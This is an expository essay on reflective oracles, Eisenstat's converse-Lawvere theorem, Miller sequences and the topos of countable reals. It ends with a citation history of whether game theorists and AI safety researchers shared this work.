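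Simmons argued for a stronger restriction, uniform continuity, because it better captures the idea that a small change in input produces a small change in output, and because it provides a measure of how finely an agent can distinguish its inputs. Mennen saw one good reason to require it. An agent's policy must be uniformly continuous if the agent has to compute its response to any desired precision with resources that do not depend on the input. But he considered ordinary continuity a better stand-in for computability. Every computable function is continuous, and every continuous function is computable with the help of some oracle. The function sin(1/x), for positive x up to 1, is computable but not uniformly continuous. Eisenstat later replaced continuity with computability relative to an oracle that all the agents share, and found that every permitted policy then belongs to some agent.

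## Reflective oracles and countable reals: two settings where full representation succeeds

The oracle that Eisenstat used came from an earlier paper on game theory. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it to describe players as ordinary parts of the world. Two players that are programs cannot predict each other by simulation, since each simulation would start another. An oracle that decides which ordinary programs halt does not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

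### An oracle that may answer at random

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The programs can also toss coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p, and the oracle's answer indicates whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For a program that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

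- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Let M be the program that queries the oracle on (M, ½) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- Suppose 1 − r is greater than ½. Then the oracle has to answer 1, so r = 1 and 1 − r = 0, which is a contradiction.
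- Suppose 1 − r is less than ½. Then the oracle has to answer 0, so r = 0 and 1 − r = 1, which is also a contradiction.

So 1 − r is exactly ½, and the oracle answers 1 half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this is true of every reflective oracle. For any other threshold p, the same calculation gives 1 − r = p. With p = 0.3, for example, the contrary program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

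The contrary program is less powerful than the agent that defeats every prediction by choosing 1 whenever the predicted probability is at most ½. The program cannot treat a probability of exactly ½ as a separate case, because the oracle may then give either answer.

Proving that a reflective oracle exists requires finding suitable answers to all questions at once, because each answer can affect the programs that other questions are about. For the contrary program alone, r determines which answer probabilities the rules allow. They allow only 1 if r < ½, only 0 if r > ½, and any number from 0 to 1 if r = ½. A fixed point of this set-valued function is a value of r that belongs to the set the function assigns to it. The only fixed point is ½, and it exists only because the oracle may randomise when r = ½.

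Shizuo Kakutani generalised Brouwer's theorem to set-valued functions with a closed graph and nonempty convex values. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to the answer probabilities for all questions and the output probabilities of all programs.

Their proof also covers programs that may run forever. For these, the oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer 1 for thresholds p below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) also requires the answers to change from 1 to 0 at a single number q between 0.3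 and 0.5.

### Players and predictors that can model themselves

In matching pennies, Ann can ask a reflective oracle whether Bob's probability of heads is greater than ½ and follow the answer. Bob can ask the same about Ann and do the opposite. If Bob's probability were above ½, Ann would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below ½ is ruled out in the same way, so Bob's probability is ½, and by the same reasoning Ann's is too. These two programs therefore play the game perfectly, which Garrabrant's continuous agents could only come close to doing.

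Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs that choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle with which the programs play it. When a game has several equilibria, the players therefore coordinate through the oracle, and the result does not explain how they could agree without it.

Later work extends the method to players who learn. A player who gives positive probability to the other players' actual strategies learns to predict them. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solve it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) with the class of strategies that a program can carry out using a reflective oracle. This class includes all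 computable strategies. A reflective oracle is not computable, but it can be limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right values, though it can't compute how close they are.

Kusum studies the corresponding problem for prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by combining all the hypotheses in a class, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. If the hypotheses can use an ordinary oracle, the best predictor for the class needs a stronger one. Giving the hypotheses that stronger oracle enlarges the class, but the best predictor for the larger class is again outside it, just as adding the missing row to a table leaves another row missing. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class.

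This affects what the predictor can learn. Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed such a sequence on which the ordinary Solomonoff predictor never fully learns the repetition, using the predictor's forecasts to choose the other bits. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns the repetition on every such sequence. Its class contains a hypothesis that predicts the repeated bits correctly and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others. The predictor can do worse than any hypothesis in its class by only a bounded amount in total, and it differs from this one only on the repeated bits, so its errors on those bits must tend to zero.

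### One table for all policies

For his theorem, Sam Eisenstat let the agents be all programs that can consult a given reflective oracle O. Numbering them makes X the set of natural numbers, and V is the interval [0, 1]. A function f: ℕ → [0, 1] is O-computable if some program, given n, is certain to halt and outputs 1 with probability f(n) and 0 otherwise. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* contains this result:

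*There is an O-computable table E: ℕ × ℕ → [0, 1] in which every O-computable function ℕ → [0, 1] is a row.*

Ordinary computability does not allow a table like this for total functions, because a list of all programs includes some that do not always halt. Eisenstat keeps these programs on the list but repairs them using his totalizing lemma, which gives a computable way to turn any program into one that is certain to halt. For any input, the repaired program outputs 0 and 1 each with at least the original probability. If the original program was certain to halt, its two probabilities already added up to 1, so the repair cannot change them.

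The repaired program queries the oracle instead of running the original. It first queries whether the original outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it moves to the half of the interval that the answer indicates, queries the oracle about the midpoint of that half, and tosses again. It makes two queries on average.

Suppose the original program outputs 1 with probability 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. The oracle's answers to the first two questions are 1 and 0, the first two binary digits. The repaired program outputs the first digit with probability ½, the second with probability ¼, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. The third question's threshold is exactly 0.625, so the oracle may give either answer. One answer leads to the digits 0.101000… and the other to 0.100111…, which are both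 binary expansions of 0.625.

Let E(x, y) be the probability that the repaired version of program x outputs 1 on input y. A single program can compute E, since it can repair any x and run the result on any y. If f is O-computable, some program x computes it. Repairing x leaves its output probabilities unchanged, so E(x, ·) is f.

No program with access to O can always decide whether E(y, y) is exactly ½, because the table could not exist if one could. Given such a program, another program could output 1 when E(y, y) is ½ and otherwise output the opposite of the oracle's answer about E(y, y). Let b be that second program's number. If E(b, b) were ½, program b would always output 1 on its own number. If E(b, b) were anything else, program b would always output the less likely value. Both cases are contradictions.

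Eisenstat also solved a version of Garrabrant's stronger problem about ubiquitous maps. For example, a fair agent a can respond to y by running the repaired version of y on the number a, so that E(a, y) = E(y, a). When a meets a copy of itself, any probability of cooperating satisfies this equation, so the oracle determines the outcome.

### Brouwer's theorem, circularly

With a full table, Lawvere's proof gives a fixed point for every operation on [0, 1] that programs can apply to coin tosses of unknown bias. One such operation is g(v) = v². To apply it to the diagonal, a program can, on input y, run the repaired version of y on y twice and output 1 only if both runs output 1. If this program has number a, then E(a, a) = E(a, a)², so E(a, a) is 0 or 1, and which of the two it is may depend on the reflective oracle.

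Eisenstat extends the argument to any continuous function f from the n-dimensional cube to itself:

1. Choose an ordinary oracle A that records enough about f to compute it, such as bounds on its values in small boxes with rational corners. Let O be a reflective oracle whose programs can also consult A.
2. Treat each number x as a code for n program numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Let D(x) be the point of the cube with coordinates E(x₁, x), …, E(xₙ, x).
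3. Each coordinate of f(D(x)) is an O-computable function of x, so it is a row of the table. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the numbers of these rows, and let a be the code for them.
4. Then D(a) = f(D(a)), so D(a) is a fixed point of f.

This proves Brouwer's theorem, but Eisenstat calls the proof circular because showing that reflective oracles exist requires Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. The argument still turns any proof that reflective oracles exist on top of every ordinary oracle A into a proof of Brouwer's theorem, so no such existence proof can be much simpler than a proof of Brouwer's theorem.

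### A sequence that contains everything computable from it

A different construction starts from Cantor's older proof that no sequence contains every real number. Given a sequence a₀, a₁, … of numbers in [0, 1], we keep the leftmost fifth of the interval if a₀ is greater than ⅖, or the rightmost fifth if a₀ is less than ⅗. Either way, a₀ is outside the part that remains. Repeating this step on the remaining interval for a₁ and each later term narrows it down to a number that is not in the sequence. But if a₀ is between ⅖ and ⅗, both choices are possible, and a program has to choose using approximations to a₀. Different approximations to the same sequence can therefore lead to different missing numbers.

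The logician Joseph Miller, in *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions* (2004), exploited this dependence. A representation of a sequence can be a record of the binary digits of all its terms. Since ½ is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…, a sequence that contains ½ has more than one representation. Miller counts a number as computable from a sequence only if one program computes that same number from every representation. He constructed a sequence μ of numbers in [0, 1] with this property:

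*If program n computes a number x in [0, 1] from every representation of μ, then μ(n) = x.*

This is a Miller sequence. Given any one representation of the sequence, a program can compute a number that the sequence lacks, but no program computes the same missing number from every representation. Miller used such sequences to show that some continuous functions have no simplest representation, meaning one computable from each of the others.

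Suppose that program n reads the first binary digit of μ(n), then returns the number 0 if the digit is 1 and the number 1 if the digit is 0. If μ(n) were greater than ½, the digit would be 1 in every representation. The program would always return 0, so μ(n) would have to be 0, a contradiction. If μ(n) were less than ½, the digit would always be 0, so μ(n) would have to be 1, which is also a contradiction. So μ(n) = ½, and the program's result depends on which binary expansion of ½ it reads. Miller's condition does not apply to this program because it does not compute a single number from μ.

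To handle this dependence, the existence proof assigns to each sequence a and program n the smallest closed interval that contains every number the program might be computing from a representation of a. For the digit-flipping program, the interval contains only 1 if a(n) is less than ½, only 0 if a(n) is greater than ½, and every number from 0 to 1 if a(n) = ½. This is the same set-valued function that the contrary program produced for the reflective oracle. A generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to infinite sequences gives a sequence μ in which each term μ(n) lies in the interval assigned to μ and program n. If program n computes x from every representation of μ, that interval contains only x, so μ(n) = x.

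### A topos with countably many real numbers

In *Topology in the topos of countable reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2026) explain why two simpler ways of making the real numbers countable fail. In the effective topos, every real number is computable, so viewed from outside there are only countably many of them. But no computable list contains them all, so they are uncountable inside the topos. Giving all programs the same ordinary oracle doesn't help, because the resulting topos still satisfies the axiom of countable choice. This axiom lets one pick an element from each set in a sequence of nonempty sets, which is enough for Cantor's interval argument that the reals are uncountable.

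In *The Countable Reals*, revised in December 2026, Bauer and Hanson construct a topos whose programs must work with every representation of a Miller sequence μ. A program that specifies a real number may produce different approximations from different representations, but they must all converge to the same number. If program m specifies a number in [0, 1], that number is μ(m). Each such number therefore appears in the sequence at the position given by its program's number, so inside the topos μ is a surjection from the natural numbers to [0, 1].

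Applying Lawvere's theorem requires a list of all functions ℕ → [0, 1], which form the Hilbert cube. Suppose program m computes such a function f. Bauer and Hanson define ℓ(m, n) as the number of a program that computes f(n) by running m on n, so μ(ℓ(m, n)) = f(n). Then E(m, n) = μ(ℓ(m, n)) is a full table indexed by the natural numbers, and by Lawvere's theorem every function from [0, 1] to itself in the topos has a fixed point.

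To prove Brouwer's theorem in k dimensions, we can divide each sequence of numbers into blocks of k, which turns the Hilbert cube into the set of all sequences of points in the k-dimensional cube. Those sequences can therefore also be listed by natural numbers, and Lawvere's theorem applies with the k-dimensional cube as V. The same method works for the Hilbert cube itself. The proof does not assume the functions are continuous. Bauer and Hanson show that no function from the real numbers to themselves has a jump in this topos, but whether all such functions are continuous remains open.

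The circle provides a check on the construction. It is countable in the topos, but the set of all sequences of points on it is not, because a quarter turn has no fixed point. Miller's existence proof fails for the circle because two opposite points have no unique smallest arc between them, so nothing can replace the intervals used in the proof.

Like Eisenstat's argument, this does not independently prove the ordinary Brouwer theorem, because the construction of μ uses a generalisation of that theorem. Bauer and Hanson call it either "ironic or fascinating" to build an intuitionistic topos from such classical results.

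The fixed points also imply a weak form of the law of excluded middle. In the topos, the function g_s, which adds a real number s to its input and cuts off the result at 0 and 1, has a fixed point y. If y is greater than ⅓, then s cannot be negative, and if y is less than ⅔, then s cannot be positive. Since y must be greater than ⅓ or less than ⅔, every real number is at least 0 or at most 0. This is not provable in constructive mathematics in general. However, it is still not true in this topos that any two real numbers are either equal or different.

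### How the two constructions correspond

None of these works compares reflective oracles with Miller sequences, so the comparison below rests only on the arguments given here.

| | Reflective oracle | Miller sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the full table | those ℕ → [0, 1] that programs compute with the oracle | all functions ℕ → [0, 1] in the topos |
| What specifies a number | the probability that a program outputs 1 | a program that approximates the number |
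| Required uniformity | one program works for all inputs, whatever random answers it receives | one program gives the same number from every representation of μ |
| Behaviour at a borderline | the answer may be random | the digit may depend on the representation |
| Source of existence | Kakutani's theorem for answer and output probabilities | Kakutani's theorem for sequences |
| What the construction gives up | closeness between agents | excluded middle and countable choice |

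An answer from a reflective oracle also resembles the statement that every real number is at least 0 or at most 0. If the oracle answers 1, the probability is at least p, and if it answers 0, the probability is at most p. Both are true when the probability is exactly p. One cannot always decide whether two numbers are equal in either setting.

Each construction can also be turned into the other. Suppose μ is a Miller sequence. For each question (M, p), let program k search for evidence that M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, or that M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. It returns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and runs forever if it finds neither. Let the oracle answer 1 to this question with probability μ(k). The search involves M's own calls to the oracle, but their answer probabilities are also terms of μ, so the program can look them up to any accuracy.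 Kleene's recursion theorem justifies this circular definition. If such evidence exists, program k finds it from every representation of μ, so μ(k) is the answer that the rules require. If none exists, the rules allow any answer. The result is a reflective oracle that also covers programs that may not halt.

The other direction starts with a reflective oracle. For each n, let program e(n) run program n on a representation of μ and, if it computes a number x, output 1 with probability x. Let μ(n) be the probability that the repaired version of e(n) outputs 1. The recursion theorem again lets the definition refer to itself. To find the digits of a term μ(m), program e(n) repeatedly queries the oracle about the repaired version of e(m), halving the interval each time and recording the answers. If μ(m) has two binary expansions, the oracle's random answer selects one. If program n computes x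 from every representation of μ, then it computes x from the one the oracle supplies. So e(n) is certain to halt and outputs 1 with probability x, which means that μ(n) = x.

Random answers and multiple representations therefore both prevent a program from obtaining one definite answer at the borderline where the diagonal argument would otherwise produce a contradiction. Miller proved that every sequence of computable numbers lacks some number computable from it, so a Miller sequence must contain a number that is not computable. The translation then implies that, with any reflective oracle, some program that always halts outputs 1 with a probability that is not computable.

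Kusum independently uses Miller's kind of uniformity, counting a hypothesis as computable from a predictor only if one program computes it from every set of approximations to the predictor's forecasts. Kusum then constructs a best predictor from which every hypothesis in its class is computable. For each probability p that a hypothesis gives to the next bit being 1, the predictor records p by forecasting ⅓ + p/3 at a reserved history. If a number x in [0, 1] is computable from this predictor, then so is the hypothesis that always gives 1 the probability x. That hypothesis belongs to the class, so x is among the recorded values of p. These values therefore form a sequence that contains every number in [0, 1] computable from the sequence itself, which is the property Miller was looking for.

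### An answer in spirit or to the letter?

Eisenstat describes his theorem as an answer to Garrabrant's question "in spirit" and leaves the topological question open. He expected a closer analogy in a cartesian closed category, perhaps one resembling the effective topos, where the functions ℕ → [0, 1] would form an exponential object. The topos in *The Countable Reals* has such an object and a surjection onto it. But the translations above do not establish that its functions are exactly those that programs can compute with a corresponding reflective oracle.

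Inside the topos, ℕ meets every condition in Garrabrant's question. Let X be ℕ, with every subset open. Every function from X to any space is then continuous, so the continuous policies form the whole Hilbert cube, and the surjection from ℕ onto it is also continuous. In ordinary mathematics the same X fails, because it is countable and the Hilbert cube is not. Garrabrant asked about ordinary spaces, so the topos also answers only an analogue of his original question.

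The topos does limit how one could prove a negative answer. Anything provable using neither excluded middle nor the axiom of choice is true in every topos. The natural numbers are a solution in this one, so any proof that no solution exists must use at least one of those principles. The same is true of any proof of Simmons's theorem about locally compact Polish spaces, because the natural numbers are such a space.

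As models of agents, both constructions lose the continuity that Garrabrant wanted from topology. When agents are numbered programs, programs 1,000 and 1,001 may have nothing in common, and a policy can treat them completely differently. Every policy of the permitted kind belongs to some agent, but the agents do not form a space in which similar agents are close together.

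## Whether the theorem connected game theorists and AI safety researchers

Garrabrant posed his question about a space of agents seven years after Abramsky and Zvesper first circulated their derivation of the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox. The two problems are closely related because in both, a collection of players or agents should be rich enough to include every permitted attitude towards its own members. Yet the written record contains no citation, shared author or event, borrowed problem or reused result that directly connects game theorists with AI safety researchers through Lawvere's theorem. The theorem did bring safety researchers into contact with logicians and category theorists. Safety researchers also drew on game theory, but for its work on equilibrium and learning.

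### The citation record

Abramsky and Zvesper's papers appeared between 2010 and 2015, so they could not cite a question from 2017. Any early citation had to come from AI safety researchers, who had good reason to include one in three texts. Fallenstein and colleagues wrote about players who reason about each other. Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* constructed a full table of policies, and Demski and Garrabrant surveyed the difficulties of embedded agents. Three later mathematical texts could have cited both groups: McCallum's *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (2020), Higuchi's survey and *The Countable Reals*.

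| Text | Lawvere | Brandenburger, Keisler, Abramsky or Zvesper | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues | not cited | none cited | cited |
| Eisenstat's post | cited | none cited | cited |
| Demski and Garrabrant | not cited | none cited | cited |
| McCallum | cited | none cited | named as the source of the problem, but not cited |
| Higuchi | cited | Abramsky and Zvesper | only McCallum's preprint |
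| *The Countable Reals* | cited | none cited | none cited |

Demski and Garrabrant list more than sixty works, so a short bibliography does not explain their omissions. Eisenstat lists only seven, including Lawvere's 1969 paper.

*The Countable Reals* does not mention Garrabrant or reflective oracles in its 34 references or its acknowledgements. This is the most surprising omission, because the paper's topos contains a table much like the one Garrabrant wanted. The paper shares two references with Eisenstat's post: Lawvere's paper and Jaap van Oosten's textbook on realizability, the technique behind the effective topos.

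Later work on the paradox, such as Yamada's and *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, has mostly stayed within epistemic game theory. No AI safety text is known to cite Abramsky and Zvesper.

### Where game theory and AI safety did meet

Safety researchers had read some game theorists on self-reference, but not the ones discussed here. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who in 1987 imagined players as Turing machines that exchange their code before the game starts. Binmore pointed out that a universal machine can predict the other players perfectly, but not while also playing. This is a diagonal argument about players, published almost twenty years before Brandenburger and Keisler's.

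Fallenstein and colleagues also used a central result of game theory, the existence of Nash equilibria. Given a finite list of questions for an oracle, and some limits on the programs involved, they construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. For the contrary program with threshold ½, the game needs three players. The first player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. The second player has to match that probability, because the third would otherwise exploit the difference. The first player's payoffs then make ½ the only equilibrium probability, and a reflective oracle must answer 1 with that same probability.

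The grain of truth problem is the clearest case of safety researchers taking up a problem from game theory. In a 1993 paper that Demski and Garrabrant cite, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who learn rationally approach a Nash equilibrium, provided that their initial beliefs give some weight to what the others actually do. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a large class of strategies for which this condition can hold. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, described their result as resolving "a longstanding open problem in game theory". The LessWrong post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem* announced a fuller treatment in 2025. The problem resembles Brandenburger and Keisler's, since both require a collection of players that can hold suitable beliefs about that collection.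 But it came from the theory of learning, and its solution did not use Brandenburger and Keisler's work.

The two groups also had an opportunity for contact through the proceedings of a 2015 conference in Taipei on logic, rationality and interaction. The proceedings included a short version of the reflective-oracle paper, and one of the three editors, Wesley Holliday, published an analysis of the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox with Eric Pacuit the following year. This is not evidence that contact occurred, because editors do not necessarily discuss a paper's connections with its authors.

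Epistemic logic, the study of formal systems for knowledge and belief, is also linked to AI safety. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) cites safety researchers' work on Löb's theorem, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's paper on agents that approve their successors. It argues that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences.

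The standard logic of belief is an example. Its agents believe every theorem and the consequences of their beliefs, and when they believe something, they also believe that they believe it. Adding self-referential sentences makes Löb's theorem true of belief, so an agent that believes "if I believe P, then P is true" also believes P. Now let P be a contradiction. The logic has an axiom that agents never believe a contradiction, so "I believe P" is always false, which makes "if I believe P, then P is true" a theorem. The agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it also believes the contradiction, which the axiom forbids. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

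This citation links game theorists and AI safety researchers on a subject close to Ann and Bob's beliefs. But the link is through Löb's theorem, which safety researchers had studied for years before Garrabrant asked about Lawvere's.

### Contacts through mathematicians

In a conversation with Garrabrant, Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that Lawvere's theorem was relevant. Yuan had already asked the same mathematical question as Garrabrant. Readers of the forum posts then pointed to older literature. One mentioned Soto-Andrade and Varela's paper on extending the theorem, and Eisenstat recommended Yanofsky's survey to a reader interested in analogies between fixed-point theorems.

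Abramsky and Zvesper (2012) had used the same literature. They start from Lawvere and Yanofsky, and their reference list includes Soto-Andrade and Varela. A reader who followed Eisenstat's recommendation would also have found Brandenburger's paradox in the list at the end of Yanofsky's survey. Nobody in the discussion under Eisenstat's post mentions the paradox.

McCallum's preprint is the strongest contact that Lawvere's theorem produced. It attempts to answer Garrabrant's question, and its abstract credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation where Garrabrant, Demski and Fallenstein worked. McCallum was outside that group, and the preprint's final section describes the agents that motivated the question and suggests further work for MIRI. The preprint also credits Alex Mennen, who had taken part in the forum discussion, with a sketch of a proof.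 But McCallum approached the question through topology and mathematical logic, not game theory.

Safety researchers and category theorists also met in person in May 2021, when MIRI's exchanges with the Topos Institute, which develops applications of category theory, led to a summit on finding the right abstractions for AI safety. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* includes the abstract of a talk proposing a categorical construction called Dialectica as a way to think about systems of several agents. Bauer presented *The Countable Reals* at the same institute a year later. Someone there could have noticed the similarity to Eisenstat's theorem, but the 2026 version of *The Countable Reals* contains no sign that anyone did.

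A reader on the AI Alignment Forum recommended a different work by Abramsky, *Domain Theory*, written with Achim Jung, for a model of agents who reason about each other's reasoning. The model builds up agents level by level, with the aim of reaching a space that does not change when another level is added. Abramsky and Zvesper built their spaces of types in the same general way, so their paper on beliefs would have been at least as relevant.

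### Was "converse Lawvere" a new name for an old property?

A reader of Eisenstat's post asked why it used the term "converse Lawvere" property when computability theory already had a standard name, the utm (universal Turing machine) property. A class of functions has this property if it contains a function that takes the number of any function in the class and an input, and returns that function's value on the input. The partial computable functions have the property, but the total computable functions do not. Eisenstat's theorem shows that the functions from ℕ to [0, 1] that programs can compute with a reflective oracle also have it.

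Eisenstat agreed with the objection. He replied that the name suggests a general problem, in which one chooses any suitable category and any object V of values and looks for an X with a full table. A small group of researchers had used the name for the case where V is the unit interval and the maps are continuous or nearly continuous. Eisenstat then kept the name when he replaced continuity with computability.

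The objection is correct for Eisenstat's theorem but less so for Garrabrant's original question. In computability theory the indices are numbers that identify programs, whereas Garrabrant was looking for an unknown topological space. "Converse" also describes the direction of his question, which "utm property" leaves out. Lawvere's theorem goes from a full table to fixed points. Garrabrant knew that every continuous operation on [0, 1] has a fixed point, and asked whether a full table exists too. Fixed points do not guarantee a full table, as the example of monotone functions into {0, 1} showed.

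Even the idea of a converse was not new. Higuchi discusses Soto-Andrade and Varela's work on larger self-representing structures under the heading "Extensions and converse questions", and warns that anyone stating a converse has to specify which of these structures are allowed.

The dispute bears on whether the groups were in contact, because each had its own word for a full table. Brandenburger and Keisler called a belief structure "complete", computability theorists called a function "universal", and Garrabrant asked for a "surjection". Anyone who searched for one of these words could easily miss work that used another.

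### Higuchi's survey as a meeting point

The second edition of Higuchi's survey, from October 2026, covers both Abramsky and Zvesper's paper and McCallum's preprint. It mentions agents only when discussing the first, where it describes the paradox as one about an agent's beliefs and another agent's assumptions. It notes there that the method extends to more than two agents.

The survey treats McCallum's preprint as a contribution to topology. It explains the two topologies and the extra condition that the diagonal argument needs, then compares this approach with Shulman's proof of Brouwer's theorem. It does not mention agents, MIRI or decision theory, although McCallum names the decision problem in the abstract and returns to it at the end. The survey gives readers no reason to suspect that both papers concern what agents can represent about each other.

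This makes sense in a survey of mathematics, because its readers need to know which assumptions each theorem uses. As a result, though, the only text that cites both lines of work does not connect them as theories of agents.

### Why there was so little contact

Both groups wanted to know how far one must restrict beliefs or policies before a collection of agents can represent all of them, so their aims were less opposed than they may seem. Garrabrant wanted a space without a hole. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that certain belief structures must have one, but they also constructed complete structures, as did Abramsky and Zvesper.

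A better explanation is that each field's results were of little use to the other. A safety researcher could have known Abramsky and Zvesper's paper well and still found nothing in it that answered Garrabrant's question. The paper's main step combines two players' tables into one table with a diagonal, but Garrabrant's agents observe other members of the same collection, so their table already has a diagonal. The paper's complete structures also record only whether a player considers a state possible, while Garrabrant needed probabilities that vary continuously.

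The theorem is also easy to use without consulting earlier applications. Its proof takes three lines, and Lawvere's paper is the natural source to cite. A long and difficult proof would have given safety researchers a reason to look for those applications and copy their methods.

Publishing in different venues probably also helped keep the groups apart. Abramsky and Zvesper published their 2012 version in the proceedings of a workshop on coalgebra, while Garrabrant and Eisenstat wrote for an online forum. But venue alone was not enough to separate the groups, since safety researchers did publish at the conference on logic, rationality and interaction, and they cited economists when economists had a problem the safety researchers wanted to solve.

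### Separate discovery or a thin link?

The case for separate discovery is that AI safety researchers documented how they came to Lawvere's theorem, and it was not through game theory. Garrabrant credits Yuan, Eisenstat cites Lawvere directly, and neither uses the vocabulary of belief structures. The application to Ann and Bob also needed composition of relations added to the theorem, while the application to programs needed randomised oracles.

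Some evidence suggests a weak link between the two groups. Both used work by Lawvere, Yanofsky, and Soto-Andrade and Varela. Yanofsky had listed the paradox as a case to examine, and Holliday worked on it and edited the volume that included the reflective-oracle paper. Higuchi later cited both lines of work. These facts make it plausible that somebody in the safety group had at least heard of the paradox.

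Game theorists and AI safety researchers probably reached their results separately. They had some reading and an editor in common, but that could be true whether or not anyone had noticed the connection between the results. There is no link in which someone explained one group's result to the other or in which a proof depended on it.

This judgement relies on the absence of citations, which is only moderately good evidence. McCallum's preprint is connected to AI safety, for example, but none of its three references is a safety text. McCallum also reported sending Garrabrant a draft in a private message, and much of the safety group's work on the problem took place in conversations, so similar exchanges with game theorists could have left no trace. A forum comment that mentions "Ann and Bob" without naming Brandenburger or Keisler would also be hard to find.

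There is stronger evidence that neither group reused the other's results, because a borrowed result would appear in the proofs. The proofs in Eisenstat's post use reflective oracles, Lawvere's argument and Kleene's recursion theorem, but nothing from Brandenburger and Keisler or from Abramsky and Zvesper.
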